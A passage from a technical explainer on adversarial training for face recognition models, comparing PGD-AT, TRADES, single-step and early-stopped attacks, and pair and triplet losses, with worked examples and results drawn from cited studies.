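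Yang and colleagues keep the margin in the attack and tested this on faces. Pang and colleagues leave both the margin and the scale out of the attack in their formulas, but they worked only with image classifiers. Dropping a CosFace margin would change the attack only through rounding, whereas dropping an ArcFace margin would also change the search direction. Pang and colleagues' stronger attack on CIFAR-10 used the training scale, which is some reason to keep the scale.

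Most face networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using their mean and spread. In training mode, a layer computes these statistics from the current batch, while in evaluation mode, which deployed models use, it relies on averages stored during training. Zhong and Deng's face networks have such a layer directly before the embedding, so in training mode each embedding depends on the other faces in the batch.

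An attack in evaluation mode searches against the function that a real attacker would face, while one in training mode searches against the function that the next update will use. Depending on the code, the nine forward passes of a training-mode attack can also alter the stored averages. Training mode also turns on dropout, which randomly zeroes values and makes the gradient noisier. These arguments are based on how the layers work, not on an experiment comparing the two modes on faces.

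A related option is to keep separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images. Pang and colleagues cite a finding that this improves classifiers trained on both. *Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2022) applies the idea to embedding models, including ones with an ArcFace loss, mainly to raise accuracy on clean images. Standard PGD-AT trains only on perturbed images, so it doesn't need separate layers.

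The PGD update above raises the loss on the true identity without specifying which other identity the embedding should move towards. Zhong and Deng instead choose another person and reduce the distance between the perturbed face's embedding and the embedding of a photograph of that person. This attack doesn't need class weight vectors, although the training loss still uses them.

Both directions have worked on faces, but in separate experiments. Zhong and Deng fine-tuned an ArcFace model on CASIA-WebFace with steered perturbations, then tried to make all 13,233 images in LFW match five chosen people, with the threshold set for a false accept rate of 0.1%. Before fine-tuning, every attempt succeeded at a budget of 5 levels. Afterwards, 5.7% succeeded at that budget, but 49.5% still did at a budget of 10 levels. The test used the same kind of steering as the training, which probably favours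 the defence, and it included only impersonation attacks, so it is hard to tell from these figures how steering would compare with Yang and colleagues' undirected search, especially against dodging.

### What the search costs

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. Yang and colleagues' settings require ten, nine of them for the attack and one for the update. CASIA-WebFace has about 490,000 images, so one pass through the data takes about 4.9 million image gradients.

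With nine attack gradients and one training gradient per update, the running time can rise about sevenfold rather than tenfold. A training gradient requires roughly three equal pieces of work per layer: the forward pass, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and the gradient with respect to its weights. The attack doesn't need the weight gradient, so code that skips it does about (9 × 2 + 3) / 3 = 7 times as much work as ordinary training. Parallel hardware doesn't remove the extra running time, because each attack step needs the image that the previous step produced.

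Fine-tuning a trained model saves the most computation, since the computationally heavy steps apply only to a short final phase. When Zhong and Deng fine-tuned face models with their full method, which adds another term to the loss, the models usually converged within three passes through the data.

A better attack objective can also reduce the number of steps needed. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues trained a more robust classifier using three attack steps with hypersphere embedding than using seven without it, which reduces the gradients computed per batch from eight to four. They measured robustness with the weaker test attack that omits scale and margin, so the real saving may be smaller.

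### Single-step training

The fastest attack takes a single step. Each batch then needs two gradient computations, including one for the training update, compared with ten for nine-step PGD. Pang and colleagues tested a single-step method, FastAT, on CIFAR-10. Training took about 11 minutes for 30 passes through the data, and the classifier correctly labeled 83.8% of clean images and 46.4% of images under a 50-step attack. Their classifier trained with ten-step PGD correctly labeled 86.8% of clean images and 51.6% under a longer, 500-step attack. Part of the difference may come from its longer training of 100 passes.

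Single-step training can also fail almost completely against multi-step attacks. Zhong and Deng trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with perturbations of up to 76.5 levels. They replaced half of each batch with single-step adversarial examples generated without a random start. The classifier was right on 99.9% of images under a single-step attack but only 3.1% under a multi-step attack. With an ArcFace loss instead of the plain softmax loss, the figures were 99.5% and 30.5%.

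The single step relies on the loss being nearly linear across the whole budget, and training can break that assumption. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2 at the start, rises to 2.0 after 3 levels in the direction of the step, and falls to 0.1 at 8 levels. One step of 8 levels lands where the loss is 0.1, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. Steps of 1 level would reach the peak and stay near it. A model can therefore reach a low training loss by bending the loss surface this way, without becoming robust.

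Zhong and Deng point to another problem, "label leaking". A single-step perturbation is such a simple function of the label that the classifier can learn to predict the label from the perturbation. This would explain why their first classifier did better on attacked digits (99.9%) than on clean ones (99.6%).

A random start makes both shortcuts harder because the step no longer begins and ends at predictable points. Pang and colleagues cite later work that found random starts critical for single-step training. This evidence comes from classifiers, so anyone who tries single-step training on faces should regularly test the model with a many-step attack during training. A single-step test would miss the failure, and it can make even models trained on multi-step attacks look more robust than they are. Zhong and Deng's fine-tuned CASIA-WebFace model accepted 5.1% of single-step impersonations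 at a budget of 10 levels, compared with 49.5% of multi-step ones.

### Stopping the search early

The early-stopped PGD in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the small steps but checks the predicted class before each one. Once the prediction is wrong, it takes at most τ more steps, where τ is a setting from 0 to 3. Full PGD would continue and could push the image deep into the region of another class. The perturbed images of different classes then overlap inside the network, which makes them hard to separate during training.

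On CIFAR-10, the method reached 89.3% accuracy on clean images and 46.1% under a 20-step attack. Standard PGD-AT reached 87.3% and 45.8%, figures that Zhang and colleagues took from an earlier paper. When they raised τ beyond 2, clean accuracy kept falling while accuracy under attack levelled off. The method saves the most steps early in training, when a few are enough to fool the model. The search needs more steps as the model becomes more robust.

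Zhang and colleagues did not test face recognition, and the stopping rule may suit it less well. An untrained model with 10,575 identities gets nearly every face wrong, so with τ = 0 the search would stop before its first step and training would start on clean images. This might be a useful way to ease into adversarial training. Later, the search would stop once the embedding was closer to another identity's weight vector than to its own. Verification can fail well before that point, in which case the rule at least lets the search continue past the perturbations that already matter. Verification can also fail when the embedding has moved far from its own vector without approaching another. The rule then never triggers, and the search takes as many steps as full PGD.

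Stopping the whole training run early is a separate technique. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* cites benchmarks in which early stopping alone gave PGD-AT classifiers almost all the gains of later improvements, including TRADES. It also avoids computing the ten gradients needed for each remaining batch.

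## TRADES: ordinary loss plus a penalty for changed predictions

TRADES lets the trainer choose how to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness. PGD-AT has no setting for this because it trains only on perturbed images. The TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed ("clean") image plus a penalty that grows when an allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction. The trainer sets the balance by choosing the penalty's weight. Zhang, Xing and colleagues derived the method for image classifiers in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019).

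### Splitting the robust error

A classifier's natural error is the share of clean images it gets wrong. Its robust error is the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget, or none at all, leads to a wrong answer. This includes every image that the classifier already gets wrong. It also includes images that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an attack can push them across. Zhang and colleagues call the share of these vulnerable but correctly classified images the boundary error, so

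robust error = natural error + boundary error

If a classifier gets 5% of images wrong and another 30% are within reach of the boundary, its robust error is 35%.

Reducing one part can increase the other. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, each "image" is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes as wide as the budget. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attack can push any point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but photographs of different people are much further apart than these stripes, so it doesn't prove that face recognition has one.

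### From the split to a training loss

Error rates count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute for each part. Zhang and colleagues start with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier h that gives each image a single score whose sign is the predicted class. They also need a loss g that falls as its input rises and is at least 1 at zero, such as g(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)). Their theorem is

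robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( G − G* ) + E [ max over x′ of g( h(x) h(x′) / λ ) ]

- G is the average of g(y h(x)), which is the ordinary loss on clean images.
- R* and G* are the lowest natural error and the lowest ordinary loss that any classifier could reach.
- ψ⁻¹ is a function that converts excess loss into excess error. It depends on the choice of g.
- x′ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of x, and λ is any positive number.

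The last term replaces the boundary error. If x is within reach of the boundary, some x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so h(x) h(x′) is at most 0 and g is at least 1. For every other image, g is at least 0. The average of g is therefore at least the share of images within reach of the boundary. The term compares two predictions of the same model, so it doesn't contain the label.

Zhang and colleagues take some shortcuts to get from this bound to a loss they can train with. They drop ψ⁻¹ and rely on λ to make up for it. For more than two classes, they replace g with the cross-entropy and move λ outside it, so that 1/λ becomes the weight of the penalty. Song and colleagues write the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as does *SORA* (2026), a recent work on faster adversarial training:

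L_TRADES = L(x, y) + β max over η in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + η) )

KL( p ‖ p′ ) = Σ_j p_j log( p_j / p′_j )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and β = 1/λ is now a weight, not an angle. The KL divergence is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that this divergence depends on the probabilities of all classes, while the ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the true class.

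The cross-entropy between the two lists equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p(x), which measures how uncertain the clean prediction is. A perturbation can't change that entropy, so maximizing either one gives the same attack. In the model update, however, minimizing the cross-entropy also favors confident clean predictions.

### What the bound guarantees

The theorem holds for any data distribution and any two-class classifier. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't be tightened in general, since for some distributions the two sides are almost equal. On the easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, they found that the right side exceeded the left by only 0.006 to 0.007.

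The bound applies to averages over the whole distribution rather than over a training sample, and like the PGD-AT guarantee, it requires the true maximum. The bound can be loose where attacks succeed easily, because g keeps growing as the attack pushes an image further past the boundary, although the image still counts as one error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who developed early-stopped PGD, derive a tighter bound by leaving out most of this excess.

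The theorem doesn't cover the KL version. Suppose a perturbation changes the probabilities of two classes from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%. The predicted class changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

The clean loss makes up for this, since it is 0.67 for such an uncertain prediction. To change a correct answer, an attack has to make a rival class at least as probable as the true class. At β = 6, the lowest total loss at which this can happen is 0.62, with clean probabilities of about 57% and 43%, a clean loss of 0.56 and a penalty of 0.06. An image whose true total is below 0.62 therefore keeps its correct class under every allowed perturbation. If the average total were 0.062, attacks could change the answer for at most 10% of images. Under PGD-AT, the corresponding limit for a single image is 0.69.

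### TRADES with class weight vectors

During training, a face recognition model's class probabilities come from a softmax over the scaled cosines with all C class weight vectors:

p_j(x) = e^(s cos θ_j) / Σ_k e^(s cos θ_k)

The training problem becomes

min over ω and W of (1/n) Σᵢ [ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ, W ) + β max over ηᵢ in S of KL( p(xᵢ) ‖ p(xᵢ + ηᵢ) ) ]

The clean loss L can be any of the margin losses. Pang and colleagues trained image classifiers with a loss of this kind, with a cosine margin in the clean loss and none in the penalty. The penalty as Zhang and colleagues define it can't include a margin because it doesn't use the label.

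Pang and colleagues' formula also omits the scale s from the penalty, which would not work for faces. With s = 1 and 10,575 identities, every identity gets a probability of roughly 0.01% for any face. Even if an attack moved an embedding from being aligned with its own identity's weight vector to being orthogonal to every weight vector, the KL divergence would be only about 0.0001.

It is also unclear how much normalised vectors and a margin help TRADES. The gain that Pang and colleagues found under PGD on CIFAR-10 disappeared under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Accuracy under FAB was 53.58% without the normalised vectors and margin, and 53.50% with them.

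Yang and colleagues include TRADES among the defences in their face recognition benchmark, but their paper gives neither the loss they used nor the value of β. It is therefore unclear whether their penalty compares class probabilities or embeddings. Anyone who wants to reproduce their TRADES results would have to look for the loss and β in the released code.

Because the penalty needs no labels, a trainer can also apply it to photographs of people who have no weight vector. Zhang and colleagues suggest using unlabelled images this way for classifiers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version of TRADES that adds extra images and takes their target predictions from an ordinarily trained model. This is attractive for face recognition because a deployed system has to compare people it was not trained on.

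### The worked example with TRADES

In the earlier example, two identities have weight vectors at 0 and 60 degrees, and an attack moves a face of the first person from 10 to 25 degrees. With s = 10 and no margin, the probabilities of the two identities are 96.8% and 3.2% for the clean face, and 70.5% and 29.5% for the perturbed one. So

KL = 0.968 log(0.968 / 0.705) + 0.032 log(0.032 / 0.295) = 0.307 − 0.071 ≈ 0.24

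The clean loss is 0.03, and with β = 6 the total is 0.032 + 6 × 0.2366 = 1.45.

The PGD-AT loss for the same perturbed face is 0.35, about a quarter of the TRADES total. That ratio depends on β, which the trainer chooses, so it doesn't measure how heavily each method weights the attack. At β = 1, the TRADES total would be 0.27. The total also depends on the order of the two lists in the KL divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* puts the perturbed prediction first, which gives a divergence of 0.43 and a total of 2.64 at β = 6.

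PGD-AT compares the perturbed prediction with the label, while the TRADES penalty compares it with the clean prediction. If a model gives the correct identity a probability of 10% both before and after the attack, the penalty can be zero, leaving only the clean loss of 2.3 to correct the model. Because the two losses measure different things, a fair comparison has to test both trained models under the same attack.

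At s = 64, the usual scale for faces, the KL divergence in the example falls to 0.004. Adding a CosFace margin to the clean loss brings the total to about 1.00, of which 0.98 comes from the clean face. PGD-AT with the same margin has a loss of 16.82 because it applies the margin to the perturbed face. If the attack moves the face to 40 degrees, past the boundary at 30, the KL divergence jumps to 11.1. At a large scale, then, the penalty stays small until a perturbation nearly changes the predicted identity.

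A trainer could use a smaller scale in the penalty, or use the label in the penalty and apply the margin to both lists of probabilities. The second option raises the KL divergence in the example from 0.004 to 5.6.

### Why the search starts from a random offset

The attack in TRADES looks for the perturbation with the largest KL divergence. At the clean image itself the divergence is zero, and it can't be negative, so the clean image is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The formula for the gradient shows this too. If z′ is the embedding of the perturbed face and p′ its probabilities, then

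∇_z′ KL = s Σ_j ( p′_j − p_j ) ∇_z′ cos θ′_j

Before the first step, p′ equals p, so every term of the gradient is zero. The gradient's sign is then zero too, and PGD would never leave the clean image. PGD-AT doesn't have this problem because its loss compares the prediction with a label, which the model never matches exactly except through rounding.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise before the first step. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, lists the same procedure:

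```
x_adv = x + 0.001 * random normal noise    # pixel values from 0 to 1
p     = class probabilities of x           # fixed during the search

repeat K times:
    q     = class probabilities of x_adv
    g     = gradient of KL(p || q) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + step size * sign(g)
    x_adv = projection of x_adv onto the budget
```

Code that keeps pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale has to use a noise standard deviation of 0.255 instead of 0.001. The noise can be this small because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even the first step has its full length.

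At a large scale, rounding can cancel the effect of the offset, just as it can stall the search in PGD-AT. Using a smaller scale in the penalty helps here too.

TRADES also requires slightly more computation than PGD-AT, because its model update uses both the clean and the perturbed image. With nine attack steps, it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with seven for PGD-AT.

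### Penalising scores or distances

A trainer could also directly penalise the squared distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings, which is 2 − 2 cos ρ, where ρ is the angle by which the attack turns the embedding.

The two penalties can rank the same attacks in opposite order. The table compares the 15-degree movement from the worked example with a 45-degree rotation out of the plane of the two weight vectors, starting from the first person's vector.

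| Movement of the embedding | KL penalty, s = 10 | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees towards the other identity | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 45 degrees out of the plane | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The out-of-plane turn hardly changes which of the two identities looks more likely, so it adds almost nothing to the KL penalty. It could still be enough for a dodging attack. If two photographs of one person are 39 degrees apart, the turn could increase that angle to 84 degrees, beyond a verification threshold of 74 degrees. A 15-degree turn could increase it only to 54 degrees, which is within the threshold.

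The KL penalty therefore protects the decision between training identities directly, but protects comparisons between pairs of photographs only indirectly. The distance penalty limits ρ, which determines whether an attack can change a verification decision. It treats all directions alike, which suits open-set use because the reference photograph's embedding may lie in any direction. But neither penalty guarantees a small ρ for people outside the training data, and neither does PGD-AT.

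Some evidence from classifiers favours KL. Adversarial logit pairing, an older method, penalises the difference between the clean and perturbed class scores without turning them into probabilities. If 10,575 weight vectors were spread evenly in 512 dimensions, the squared change in the cosines would be about 21 times the squared distance between the embeddings, so on faces the logit pairing penalty would be close to a distance penalty. Pang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10. Under a 500-step attack, logit pairing had 50.1% accuracy and TRADES had 54.8%, although logit pairing did better on clean images (87.2% against 84.6%). This is weak evidence about faces, because the classifiers had only ten classes and logit pairing also differs from TRADES in using a different search and training on the perturbed images' labels.

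### Choosing β

A larger β buys robustness with clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a small network on CIFAR-10, with these results under a 20-step attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point under attack and loses 2 on clean images. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the same range. Zhang and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10.

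Most later work sets β = 6. With that value, a larger network trained with TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-AT model. Stopping PGD-AT training early can close most of such a gap in accuracy under attack. Song and colleagues kept β = 6 for CIFAR-100, where TRADES reached 52.1% on clean images and 27.3% under attack, compared with 55.9% and 23.3% for PGD-AT.

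There is little reason to expect β = 6 to be right for faces. The KL divergence depends on the scale s and the number of identities. In the worked example, it changes by a factor of about 60 between s = 10 and s = 64. A trainer has to choose β again for each scale by measuring verification accuracy and robustness on people outside the training set.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that the clean loss dominates the TRADES objective in the first epochs. This makes sense because an untrained model gives similar probabilities to every image, and a perturbation can't change them much.

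### Lowering the penalty by drawing embeddings together

Training can lower the penalty without making the model harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm updates both the clean and the perturbed prediction, so the two can also become more alike if the clean prediction becomes less certain. A face model can do this by moving all embeddings closer together.

Suppose every angle in the worked example shrinks by the same factor, including the angle between the weight vectors. The attack still takes the face three quarters of the way from its starting point to the boundary. The losses, with s = 10, β = 6 and no margin, are:

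| Angle between weight vectors | Clean loss | KL | TRADES total | PGD-AT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.03 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| 30° | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 20° | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0° | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Halving the angles reduces the TRADES total by more than half, even though the clean loss rises tenfold and the attack is as close to success as before. The PGD-AT loss rises because it penalizes a low probability for the correct identity on the perturbed face.

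In the extreme case, every face has the same embedding, so no attack can change the model's predictions. Similarly, in the stripes example, TRADES tends towards a classifier that always gives the same answer as β grows. With 10,575 identities, the collapsed face model has a clean loss of log 10,575 = 9.27. At β = 6, a model with almost no clean loss has a higher total loss than this if its average KL divergence is above 1.54, for instance if attacks typically cut the correct identity's probability from nearly 100% to below 21%. With PGD-AT, that probability would have to fall to about 0.01% before the collapsed model had the lower loss.

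A large scale can remove the incentive to compress the angles, as long as attacks stay on the right side of the boundary. At s = 64, halving the angles in the example raises the TRADES total from 0.02 to 1.17. A margin in the clean loss also helps. With CosFace at s = 64 and m = 0.35, the collapsed model's clean loss is 31.7 instead of 9.27. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) add terms to adversarial training that pull embeddings towards the weight vectors of their own classes and push classes apart. They report better robustness, and the separation term should also counteract this compression. A distance penalty needs something to counteract compression at any scale, since halving all angles cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

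Compression would also require a lower verification threshold. If all angles halve, two strangers' embeddings that were at right angles end up 45 degrees apart, and their squared distance falls from 2 to 0.59. A threshold of 1.445, or 74 degrees, would then accept them as the same person. Lowering it to 0.40, or 37 degrees, would restore the original decisions on clean pairs.

After that correction, an impersonation attack on these two strangers needs to turn the embedding only 8 degrees instead of 16. Smaller movement under attack therefore indicates robustness only if the movement has shrunk more than the gap between the pairs and the threshold has. Yang and colleagues plot the distances of same-person and different-person pairs, with the thresholds, for ordinary and adversarial training. Such a plot can show compression that would not be visible in the training loss.

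## Training with pairs and triplets in place of class weights

A deployed system compares two embeddings, and the training loss can do the same instead of using class weight vectors. Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet this way. The trainer still needs identity labels, but only to know which photographs show the same person. This removes the mismatch between training and deployment, and the attacks used in training can be the same dodging and impersonation attacks that a real system faces. The drawback is that the loss for one photograph now depends on which other photographs the trainer compares it with.

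### Contrastive and triplet losses

Let d(a, b) = ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ be the distance between two embeddings of length one, which is the square root of D. The contrastive loss takes a pair of images:

- same person: ℓ = d(a, b)
- different people: ℓ = max(0, m − d(a, b))

It pulls photographs of one person together and pushes different people apart until they are at least the margin m away from each other.

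The triplet loss takes an anchor a, a positive p (another photograph of the same person) and a negative n (a photograph of someone else):

ℓ(a, p, n) = max(0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

The triplet loss is zero once the negative is at least m further from the anchor than the positive is. Some versions use the squared distance D instead of the distance d.

The contrastive loss is closer than the triplet loss to verification, which applies one threshold to everybody. The triplet loss only compares distances from the same anchor. Suppose one person's photographs are 0.9 apart with the nearest stranger at 1.2, and another person's are 0.3 apart with the nearest stranger at 0.6. With m = 0.2, the triplet loss is zero for both, but any threshold that accepts the first person's photographs also accepts the stranger nearest the second person.

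### Which image the attack changes

The most direct min-max problem perturbs every training image at once:

min over ω of max over η₁, …, η_n in S of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the average loss over all the pairs or triplets that contain image i. With class weights, the loss for one image doesn't depend on how the attack changes the others, so the trainer can attack each image separately. Here the best perturbation of one photograph depends on the perturbations of all the photographs it is compared with.

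Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, reject this version as too expensive, since the trainer would have to perturb the whole training set before each update. It also fits badly with the usual practice of training on small batches and selecting pairs or triplets within them. They move the maximum inside the sum and perturb one member of each pair or triplet. If that member is the positive, the problem becomes

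min over ω of the average over triplets of [ max over η in S of ℓ(a, p + η, n) ]

This also matches the attacks on deployed systems, where the attacker alters one image and the reference stays fixed.

The choice of member determines which attack the model trains against:

| Perturbed image | Distance that changes | Corresponding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | anchor to positive | dodging |
| Negative | anchor to negative | impersonation |
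| Anchor | both | a mixture of the two |

Panum and colleagues perturb the positive because very small distances to negatives can make training unstable. The gradient of the distance d with respect to an embedding always has length one, so when two embeddings almost coincide, tiny differences between them determine its direction. The drawback of perturbing the positive is that training includes only dodging attacks.

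Another version keeps the ordinary pair or triplet loss on clean images and adds a penalty, λ max d(x + η, x), for moving an image's embedding. This corresponds to TRADES with a distance penalty, while the version that perturbs one member of the pair or triplet corresponds to PGD-AT. As in TRADES, the search for the η that maximizes the penalty needs a random start.

### Choosing hard negatives

The model learns nothing from most triplets. If the embeddings of two photographs of one person are 39 degrees apart and a stranger's is 90 degrees from the anchor, the distances are 0.67 and 1.41. With a margin of m = 0.2, the loss and its gradient are both zero. PGD would not move the image, so it should maximise d(a, p) − d(a, n) without the cut-off at zero.

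People who train with triplets look for hard negatives, which are photographs of other people whose embeddings lie close to the anchor's. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) lists sampling informative triplets as a difficulty of the triplet loss even in ordinary training. In adversarial training, the nearest negative may also change when the attack moves the anchor's embedding, so *StyleAT*, which trains with triplet losses, selects the negative after the perturbation.

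*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) measures how much this choice matters for image classifiers. It adds a triplet loss to the cross-entropy of PGD-AT. The anchor is the perturbed image, the positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is the nearest clean image of another class in a batch. To save time, the attack raises only the cross-entropy.

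Adding the triplet loss to PGD-AT raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.2% to 50.0% under a 20-step attack with 20 random restarts. With a randomly chosen negative, accuracy was only 45.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the hard negatives. Perturbing the positive instead of the anchor gave 49.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the triplet loss raised accuracy under attack by only 1.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points.

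Harder negatives improved robustness only up to a point. When Mao and colleagues searched larger batches for the nearest negative, accuracy under a 20-step attack peaked at 51.2% with 1,000 candidates and fell to 50.2% with 2,000. Larger searches also slowed training, from 1.8 seconds per step with a random negative to 3.6 with 1,000 candidates and 6.0 with 2,000.

Another option is to generate the negatives. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, use a generative network to change the identity in a photograph while keeping the pose, head tilt and hair. The original and altered faces form a hard different-person pair for a contrastive loss. Combined with adversarial training, this gave higher clean accuracy than earlier methods, and higher robust accuracy under white-box attacks that simulate physical changes to the face. Training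 needed only a weak attack.

### Why triplet training can collapse

Hard negatives and strong attacks together can make a model give every image the same embedding. All distances are then zero, and the triplet loss equals m, which is low when m = 0.2. In the earlier example, an attack moves a face from 10 to 25 degrees, with another photograph of the same person at −20 degrees and a stranger at 40. The attack raises the triplet loss from 0.20 to 0.70, so a collapsed model would have a lower loss on this triplet. A collapsed classifier with 10,575 identities and no margin has a loss of 9.27, so a model has much less incentive to collapse in PGD-AT.

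Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* that direct adversarial training of triplet models collapses in practice. The first of the two remedies they tried replaces all three images with versions attacked to move their embeddings as far as possible from where they started, in any direction. This avoids collapse, but the direction of movement often has little to do with the triplet. A hard triplet can become easy, and the correction can push an embedding towards the wrong class.

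The second remedy, the anti-collapse triplet, leaves the anchor clean and perturbs the positive and the negative so that their embeddings move towards each other. The model then learns to separate them. If the attack succeeds completely, both are equally far from the anchor and the loss equals the margin m. Collapse gives the same loss, so the model can't lower its loss by collapsing.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, using species that were not in the training data. Their attack altered an image that ranked in the top 1% of matches for a query, with a budget of 2 levels out of 255. On average, the image ended up 99.6% of the way down the ranking in the undefended model, 79% with the first remedy and 5% with the anti-collapse triplet. At a budget of 8 levels, it ended up 38% of the way down with the anti-collapse triplet. But the share of clean images whose nearest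 neighbour was the right species fell from 53.9% to 27.5% with the anti-collapse triplet and to 8.5% with the first remedy.

### Results on classes outside the training data

Panum and colleagues found a much smaller loss of clean accuracy with a weaker training attack. They trained a 50-layer network on photographs of birds, cars and products sold online, holding out half of the classes in each set for testing. The training attack added random noise to the positive and then took a single gradient step, while the test attack took five steps. Both had a budget of 2.55 levels. Accuracy here is the share of test images whose nearest other image in the test set belongs to the same class.

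| Data and loss | Clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, contrastive | 59.1% → 58.2% | 3.9% → 20.3% |
| Birds, triplet | 59.3% → 53.4% | 4.0% → 16.9% |
| Cars, contrastive | 74.0% → 72.1% | 1.4% → 35.7% |
| Cars, triplet | 74.0% → 71.9% | 0.7% → 36.2% |
| Products, contrastive | 71.8% → 66.7% | 0.7% → 53.6% |
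| Products, triplet | 69.6% → 64.0% | 0.2% → 39.3% |

The robustness carries over to classes the model has never seen, which is what face recognition needs. The product photographs are the closest to face data in having many classes with few images each, with about 11,300 training classes and around five images per class. On these photographs, the contrastive loss did clearly better than the triplet loss under attack.

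These conditions are still easier than the usual ones for faces. The budget is less than a third of the 8 levels that Yang and colleagues used, and five steps make a fairly weak test. The attack pushed each image away from its nearest neighbour of the same class, so the test, like the training, resembled dodging. It did not measure how well these models would resist impersonation.

### A triplet term for face models

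Zhong and Deng's full method for face models, from 2019, adds a triplet term to the ArcFace loss. If x′ is the result of steering a source photograph x towards a target photograph t, the added term is

max(0, m + D(x′, x) − D(x′, t))

The perturbed face is the anchor, its clean version is the positive, and the target is the negative. The trainer doesn't need to search for hard negatives, because the attack brings the anchor close to the negative. At the start of each epoch, the trainer randomly assigns half of the identities as sources and the rest as targets.

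The margin m sets how far an attack can turn an embedding before the term penalises it. If the source and target embeddings start at right angles and the attack turns the source straight towards the target by ρ degrees, the term is zero when cos ρ − sin ρ ≥ m/2. Zhong and Deng set m to 0.2, 1.2 and 1.4 for their three training sets, which allows turns of about 41, 20 and 15 degrees. With a threshold of 74 degrees, a 16-degree turn is enough for impersonation, so only the largest margin would rule it out.

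The baseline is the fine-tuning described earlier, which uses steered perturbations but no triplet term. The table gives the share of impersonation attempts that succeeded under the multi-step attack. Every attempt against the undefended models succeeded at both budgets.

| Training set | Identities | Budget 5, without → with triplet term | Budget 10, without → with triplet term |
|---|---|---|---|
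| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 5.7% → 3.5% | 49.5% → 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 5.5% → 6.1% | 63.8% → 35.6% |
| MS1M | 85,164 | 20.1% → 7.9% | 62.6% → 61.4% |

The term nearly halves the success rate at a budget of 10 on the two smaller sets, but hardly changes it on MS1M. Zhong and Deng recommend fine-tuning such a model on a large dataset with fewer identities. When they fine-tuned the MS1M model on VGGFace2, the success rate fell to 19.5%. The number of identities may not be the cause, because VGGFace2 also has about 360 photographs per person to MS1M's 45 or so, which gives the model far more variation within each identity.

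### Contrastive pre-training on faces

A 2021 experiment tried to reduce the need for labels by training in two stages. The first used a different contrastive loss, which makes an image's embedding more similar to that of its attacked version than to those of the other images in the batch. This loss has the form of the softmax loss, with the other images' embeddings in place of the class weight vectors. The second stage was adversarial fine-tuning with a triplet loss. Both stages used PGD with a budget of 8 levels and up to seven steps of 2 levels, on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs.

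After 500 passes of pre-training and 50 of fine-tuning, the model was about as robust as one given 250 passes of triplet adversarial training alone. The method therefore reduced the amount of training on labelled data but not the total computation. Using some labels during pre-training raised accuracy by roughly 30%.

These results provide little evidence about verification. The adversarially trained models scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, probably because the positive in an attacked triplet could be an altered copy of the anchor. Matching a photograph with a slightly changed copy of itself is easier than matching two different photographs of the same person. Later work on face recognition has kept the triplet loss, as in *StyleAT*, but has not made this kind of pre-training a standard defence.

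### Compared with class weights

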